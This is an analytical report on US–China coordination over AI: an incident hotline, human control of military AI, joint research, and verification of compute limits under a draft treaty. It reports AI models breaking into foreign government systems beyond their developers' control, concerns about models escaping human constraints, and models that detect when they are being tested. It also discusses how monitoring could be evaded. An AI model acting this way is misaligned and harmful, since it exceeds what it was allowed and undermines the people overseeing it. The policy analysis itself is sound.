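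A sensible threshold would probably cover events that cross a border, that the developer has not yet contained, and that the victim could mistake for a deliberate operation. Even this threshold would have covered few of the incidents known so far. In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Other American models attacked systems in the United States and Mexico, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. None of these reports names a Chinese victim. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia or Mexico unless the United States and China had agreed to report serious incidents wherever they happened.

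Rossiyskaya Gazeta adds that the developers were slow to discover what their models had done. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so the channel depends on domestic reporting as much as on diplomacy. Open-weight models make this worse because anyone can run them. Bessent's definition covers incidents involving each country's own models, but when a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model in an attack, Beijing may know no more about it than Washington does, leaving neither government in a position to give the first warning.

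One government could warn the other about an attack by an AI model without revealing how it built the model. The receiver needs to know which addresses the attack came from, when it began, which systems the model entered and how to shut it out. Some of this information is still sensitive, because a list of the weaknesses the model exploited could help the other side exploit them elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the governments begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

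The receiver also has to believe the message, which is harder with a cyberattack than with a nuclear incident. Anyone with the right instruments can measure radiation, but a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim that it was an accident. Technical details would help, because a sender that really wants to stop the intrusion can supply information that the victim's engineers can test at once. A record of honest warnings about smaller incidents would help more, which is a reason to start using the line before a major incident.

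Finally, a hotline helps only if someone answers it. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Both times a means of contact existed, but Beijing chose not to use it at once. A duty to answer within a fixed time, even just to confirm receipt, would address this weakness.

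In the September agreement, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They had not yet concluded it, but it may help if an AI incident affects a military network, because officers on both sides would need to talk to each other and a line between civilian ministries might be too slow.

### Humans in military decisions

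The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Neither government put such an agreement into a written statement after the talks.

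If the presidents did agree to this, they went much further than Biden and Xi had in Lima. The decision to use nuclear weapons is one that a head of state might have to make once, whereas "any military decisions" would include choosing targets, defending ships against missiles and steering drones whose radio links have been jammed. Both armed forces are working on systems to automate these tasks, some of which a human would be too slow to do.

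In the same interview, however, Bessent went on to make two much weaker commitments. He said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An officer who approves a campaign has been involved in launching it, even if software then chooses every target. No government is likely to start a war without a human decision, so the second, weaker commitment rules out very little.

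Existing policies leave similar room. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable as those that are lethal, work without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon with all these characteristics, so both governments could sincerely accept Bessent's sentence without changing anything they do.

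Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Wang Yi had used nearly the same phrase in October when discussing AI in general. The most likely explanation is that the presidents expressed a common view in conversation and Bessent described it as an agreement. That common view would still have some value, particularly if their officials put it in writing. Until they do, the Lima statement remains the only commitment on military AI that both governments have published in matching words.

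The two countries' record in larger meetings gives little reason to expect more. Since 2023 governments have met at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea began:

| REAIM summit | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
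| Seoul, September 2024 | A more specific "Blueprint for Action", endorsed by about 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles, signed by 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of these texts is binding. The A Coruña principles include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. They address the same issues as the agreement that Bessent described nine months later, but the United States and China both declined to sign them.

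In September 2024, China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In November, it accepted the same principle from Biden. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or it may have preferred to make the concession to the American president, who could offer something in return, rather than to a conference. The Trump administration distrusts multilateral texts for its own reasons. A joint statement by Trump and Xi may therefore be easier to obtain than both countries' signatures at the next REAIM summit, although 35 countries have shown that the wording is not the obstacle.

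### What changed minds

Fifteen months before the September agreement, American and Chinese officials were not holding talks on AI, and Trump was about to publish a plan for global dominance in AI. Analysts have offered several explanations for the change, some better supported than others.

Anthropic announced Mythos a month before the presidents agreed on a dialogue, and Chow reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised high-level concern about AI in both countries. But neither government's official text mentions Mythos or gives any particular event as the reason for the talks, so the claim that the model caused them is an inference. It is a strong one, because the model gave both governments the same reason to worry at the same time.

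The incidents at American laboratories explain the channel better than they explain the dialogue. Several had become public by the time Bessent met He Lifeng, and Washington's proposal was specifically for alerts. Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes the incidents as the background to the agreement, but a Russian newspaper has no special knowledge of why American officials acted. Bessent said more generally that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two accounts are consistent, since a model that attacks foreign computers without orders could obviously cause a misunderstanding, but Bessent did not connect his explanation to the incidents.

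The third candidate, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, came too late. Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published it in November 2026. The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet.

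The essay cannot have caused the agreements that the presidents made in May and September, but it may have resulted from them, if Party theorists were explaining to officials why their government was now discussing the subject with Americans. China's AI safety framework had already listed loss of control among the risks in 2024, but the worry was now appearing in a more senior publication. A Chinese negotiator who raises loss of control in the next round of talks can now cite the Party's own journal.

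Ordinary diplomacy may explain the talks as much as fear does. Bessent called the presidents' meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and the leaders need something to announce at each one. A dialogue on AI is easy to agree to and offends few people at home. Some Americans also hope to learn about China from the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She hoped to understand China's vulnerabilities and, if necessary, exploit them. This motive will keep Washington talking even if its fear of accidents fades, but Chinese officials can read her remarks too and have good reason to be guarded.

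Washington still cares at least as much about winning the AI race as about preventing accidents. In June Bessent said that China getting ahead was the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026), published eleven days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, quoted his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. After Shenzhen he argued that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent did most to create the channel, but he sees it as an addition to the race and has never offered to slow down in return for it.

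### A stalling device or a habit of contact

Sceptics of coordination can make a strong case from this record. The governments have published two matching sentences on AI, neither of which obliges them to do anything. No one can verify whether a human was involved in a military decision, or whether a government kept quiet about an incident it should have reported. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

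A harsher version of the argument is that China is stalling, offering dialogue to discourage new American restrictions while its companies catch up. The Commerce Department reportedly held off blacklisting Chinese companies to avoid tension with Beijing, which is some evidence for this view. But if Beijing was relying on the talks to prevent the new chip controls of November, the talks failed. Chinese officials could likewise suspect that Washington uses friendly summits to keep rare earths flowing while it works to extend its lead. Nothing either government has done so far rules out stalling by either side, and both could be doing it at once.

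Defenders of the talks usually reply that rivals need a habit of contact before they can agree on anything harder. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, make this argument in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued it for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University's centre on AI governance credited the May meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework".

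History supports this reply when the contact has rules. In 1972, after years of dangerous maneuvers by their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It set out what captains should avoid and which signals they should use, and naval officers met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less frequent. Washington and Beijing began similar maritime talks in 1998 but without comparable rules, and the fatal collision followed in 2001. This suggests that, in addition to regular meetings, officials need specific events to review and a standard to review them against.

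The contact also has to continue when relations are bad, and Beijing's record on this is poor. In August 2022 it cancelled those maritime talks, along with other military contacts, because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has treated contact as a favour that it can withdraw, while American officials tend to see it as a safety measure that both sides need most when relations are worst. If an incident channel closed during a crisis over Taiwan, it would be unavailable when someone was most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack.

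So far the AI talks have survived only a milder test, the new chip controls. Their place within the trade consultations may have helped. Unlike the diplomats and technical experts in Geneva, He Lifeng and Bessent have direct access to their presidents and a truce to protect. But neither man's ministry tests AI models or runs a cyber defence centre, and a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI dialogue.

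Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could improve the channel considerably there without solving any of the harder problems. Each could name the office that will answer messages, and the two offices could exchange a test message once a week. The tests would reveal no secrets, and both governments would quickly notice if they stopped.

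## Scientists, shared research and the means of verification

American and Chinese scientists were publishing together on AI long before their presidents discussed it. Since 2023, some of the most senior have also met to write joint requests to governments. Other researchers are working out how one country could check that another is keeping an AI agreement. None of this work binds a government. But verified limits, the highest of the five levels of coordination, would first require someone to develop technical methods that both governments trust.

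### How far research has drifted apart

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) finds that the United States and China are becoming more separate in AI research, even though their researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries. The number of joint papers has kept growing, but more slowly than expected for two countries that produce so much research.

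To work out what to expect, they took almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, plus about 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year they built one network of countries linked by joint papers and another of countries linked by citations. They then generated 500 random versions of each network. In these, each country keeps roughly the same number of partners and the same total of joint papers or citations, but who works with whom is left to chance. Each pair of countries gets a score:

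z = (real number − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

Suppose the random networks give two countries 1,000 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the two countries actually wrote 800, their total is unusually low, at two standard deviations below the average (z = −2). Gallo and colleagues count a tie as significantly strong when z is above 2.

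Between 2000 and 2021 the American–Chinese score fell for both joint papers and citations. The decline began well before the main chip controls of 2022, and before the China Initiative, under which the US government investigated Chinese researchers between 2018 and 2022. Those policies may have worsened it, but they can't have started it. Distance and language also affect who works with whom, and the random networks ignore them. That could explain a low score, but distance and language hardly change, so they can't explain the decline.

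Other countries have moved in different directions:

| Trend from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

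The last row is the least certain, because under a variant of the method Australia moves closer to both powers and Russia moves away from the United States. The table also shows only the direction of change. Indian researchers still work with American researchers significantly more than chance would predict, and from 2017 to 2021 the United States had strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17.

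Gallo and colleagues call the countries in the second row bridges and think they keep knowledge flowing between the two sides. That is plausible, but the study measures each country's ties with the two powers and doesn't trace ideas passing between the powers through a third country. Research ties have also been a poor guide to diplomacy. India, Singapore and South Korea were all moving closer to China in research, and they are now in the inner circle of Pax Silica.

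The study's AI papers end in 2021, so it does not measure the effects of the chip controls or the two action plans. It also leaves out downloading and adapting a foreign model, a newer way of building on foreign work. Bucknall and colleagues found that in safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead since. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, though, so the joint work is a small part of the field.

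### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started it in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, joined later. It has met five times, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, and each meeting produced a statement:

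- **Oxford, 2023:** The scientists warned that future systems might escape human control and asked governments to create an international process for coordinating on advanced AI, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records.
- **Beijing, 2024:** They proposed "red lines", meaning things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or carrying out cyberattacks on its own.
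- **Venice, 2024:** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare for emergencies and pay for independent research on verification. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines.
- **Shanghai, 2025:** The scientists again asked for red lines, and for research on systems that are safe by design.
- **London, 2026:** The declaration concerns the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

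The Venice statement is the most useful to a negotiator because it suggests how the rules might be enforced. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the statement proposed that an international body could eventually make market access depend on compliance. A company that ignored the red lines would then lose customers abroad, even if its own government did nothing.

Many of the same scientists signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* names Zhang and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among them. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

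It is harder to tell whether the dialogues have changed policy in smaller ways. They have reached officials. Concordia AI reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese government officials around the time of the Shanghai meeting. Chinese leaders have also begun to use similar language. MIRI quotes Xi Jinping telling a conference in 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". China's AI safety framework had already listed loss of control as a risk in September 2024, some months after the Beijing meeting.

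That sequence fits with the dialogues having had an influence, but doesn't prove it. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration before the Beijing meeting, and its leaders have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has warned that self-improving systems could escape control. The dialogues may have mattered most by giving eminent foreign support to Chinese scientists who already held this view. Any effect on Washington is even harder to find, since the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

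### The Singapore Consensus

A research agenda requires less of governments than a red line does, and more people have been willing to put their names to one. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers, officials and companies to decide which AI safety problems most need work. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits the resulting Singapore Consensus to more than 100 experts from 11 countries. They met again in May 2026, and the updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), has contributors from 13 countries.

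The 2025 version covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a fourth, societal resilience, on the grounds that prevention alone has not been enough. It gives special attention to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Researchers want ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

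The contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Singapore thus involved Chinese AI companies, none of which reviewed the International AI Safety Report by the summits' own scientists. But nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is listed, and the last two make some of the strongest open-weight models. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes contributed, as did two people from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research academy, but nobody from the American institute, CAISI, did. All the contributors took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

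Although their report is a research agenda, Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Developers did not use them and, according to the report, need stronger incentives and more accountability. Only governments and customers can make companies use any better methods that scientists agree on in Singapore.

### What rivals can safely share

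The Singapore Consensus says that sharing much of this research would serve everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Bucknall and colleagues give a way of checking that claim. They ask four questions about any proposed joint research:

1. Would it make the world's most capable AI systems more capable still?
2. Would it help the rival catch up or get ahead?
3. Would it reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid?
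4. Would it give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm?

They then apply these questions to four areas of research:

| Area | Why some of it is safe to share | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, without improving the model | Inspectors could learn about a site's security, or a partner could build in a way to cheat |
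| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Countries and companies may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Software for running tests reveals few secrets | A shared computing cluster could also train harmful models |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false answers need no secret knowledge | Tests for dangerous abilities may reveal secrets and show how to bring those abilities out |

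Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two. They don't rank the areas within each pair or compare the benefits. An example from evaluation shows why the last two are harder. Telling a model to reason step by step, as the American institute did in the first joint test, helps a tester find out what the model can do, but it helps anyone selling the model just as much.

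The good rating for verification applies more to research on the methods than to their use. Two teams can develop a way to measure computing power without seeing each other's data centres, but using it eventually requires somebody to go inside one. Designing an on-chip monitoring device may also require detailed knowledge of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

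By these criteria, the Singapore claim holds for some of its priorities but is too optimistic about others. A shared method of screening orders for synthetic DNA gives neither country an advantage, but a rival could learn a great deal from a study of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Among the protocols, a shared definition of an AI incident, which scientists could draft for the two governments, looks especially promising because Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents but have not publicly said what counts as one.

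### How to check a limit on AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development if that became necessary. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the world lacks these tools. The signatories evidently don't think a government could simply announce a limit and rely on it.

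Most proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model, because inspectors can estimate it from physical facts:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In practice a training run might use half of that, or about 10¹⁵. At that rate, 16 of the chips need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. A site with 10,000 of them could do 10²⁴ in just over a day. So if inspectors know where the large groups of chips are, they also know where a large training run could take place.

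The fullest survey of ways to find and watch the chips comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty depends on them. Each method has gaps:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chips that manufacturers sold openly | Smuggled chips and makers who keep their records closed | Usable now if companies cooperate |
| Satellites and power data | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Usable now |
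| Inspectors and cameras | The chips at a known site and broadly how their owner uses them | Sites nobody has declared | Usable now if governments allow access |
| Monitoring built into chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Chips whose owners tamper with them | Probably years away for use against a state |
| Rerunning declared training | False descriptions of a training run | Runs nobody declared | Early research |
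| Whistleblowers and spies | Hidden sites and false records | Small teams that keep their secrets | Spying is routine, but whistleblowers lack international protection |

#### Counting and locating the chips

So few companies make AI chips and the fast memory they need that their sales records would account for most of the world's supply. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would have to open their records too. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could do 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

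Satellites can find the largest sites because of their electricity use. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, and power lines that can carry that much are visible from space. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that nobody has replaced the furnaces with computers.

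Chips could also report their location after an update to their built-in software. This would help against ordinary smugglers, but an owner can refuse the update, and a government could probably defeat the location reporting.

#### Looking inside data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and seal the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already does this kind of work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, so that a company could run its existing models but not train a large new one.

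This distinction between training and ordinary use is becoming less reliable. In much of today's training, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, and producing answers looks like ordinary use. A monitor built into the chip might detect more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version strong enough for use between states would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take two to five years from then.

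#### Checking a declared training run

A developer can declare what it trained, hand over the code and data, and let inspectors repeat part of the work. If they get the same result, the description was probably true for that part. This check cannot detect a run the developer never declared, so inspectors also need to account for the chips' time. If a site could have done 10²⁴ operations in a month and the declared work accounts for only half of them, the owner needs to explain how the remaining capacity was used.

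Companies will resist showing their code and data to foreigners. Cryptographers are working on proofs that a computation took place as described, without revealing what went into it. But Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying the use of computing power as still at an early stage, so for now an inspector would have to either see the code and data or trust the developer's account.

#### People who know

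Large secret projects need many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Intelligence services can notice when such people change jobs or stop publishing, and any of the staff might report a violation. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

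These protections would work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could call a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would risk a long prison sentence before any offer of asylum could help. Washington would therefore learn less from a lack of reports in China than Beijing would from a lack of reports in the United States. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice in either country.

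### The draft agreement against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues combine all these methods in a complete treaty. They work at MIRI, and they believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft would stop its development, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing models. Its main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

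| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start below the level of computing power developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can predict how large a model must be to become dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computing power each year. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

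The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or chips more efficient, since either would let people do more with less hardware.

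The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member council that other powers could join later. The council would act only by consensus and would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so any member could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

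A veto would look suspicious, and the draft lets countries respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. But having so few steps between a refused inspection and an attack is dangerous. If both governments accepted the rest of the treaty, adopting the rule from the chemical weapons treaty would be an obvious improvement.

### Objections and replies

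Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. But they argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. That argument works only if leaders come to believe the figure. Even then, a government that fears a disaster needs some confidence that its rival will hold back, as the 1/L threshold in the two-player example showed, and verification can help provide it.

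Others prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that a ban must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as who trains the next one. Chips are also spreading, and governments that see the military value of AI may start building secret data centres. These are good arguments for preparing early but weaker ones for stopping now, since a government can count chips and test inspection methods without banning anything.

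The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say that they dislike it but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what had taken 432, and eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. If the estimate is right, a limit on computing power alone would fail within a few years. But research is also the hardest thing to police, because it doesn't need a large power supply that inspectors could detect. The draft's only means of checking are interviews, job monitoring and auditors placed inside risky organisations.

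Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments. The authors reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

A further objection is that a government could keep its monitored chips, expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass the treaty's limit within hours. But the treaty's drafters deliberately set that limit far below the level they consider dangerous. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would take the same chips about four months, giving other countries time to respond, unless better methods had made such a large run unnecessary.

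Events since the draft was written have weakened one of its assumptions. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By July 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A model that does research can improve its successors without a new training run, while running on chips that an inspector would record as serving users. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling such research would need much more intrusive monitoring.

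### Starting with smaller steps

The draft treaty includes a path of six stages, which its authors offer as one possibility:

1. The two presidents declare shared principles, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Research on verification begins.
2. Their officials open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
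3. The two countries negotiate the limits and test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Scientists use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under supervision.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have skipped most of the first. They have made no joint promise about cyberattacks on vital systems. Such a promise would be easier to accept than a limit on training, but hard to verify, since attackers usually deny responsibility.

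Research on verification could start without any such promise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building a computing cluster for joint safety research and testing the monitoring methods on it. Such a cluster could be small and stand in a third country, perhaps one whose scientists already work with both sides. American and Chinese engineers could take turns hiding a forbidden training run on it while the others tried to find it. This would be a cheaper version of the 1988 nuclear experiment, and neither government would have to open its own data centres to find out whether the methods work.
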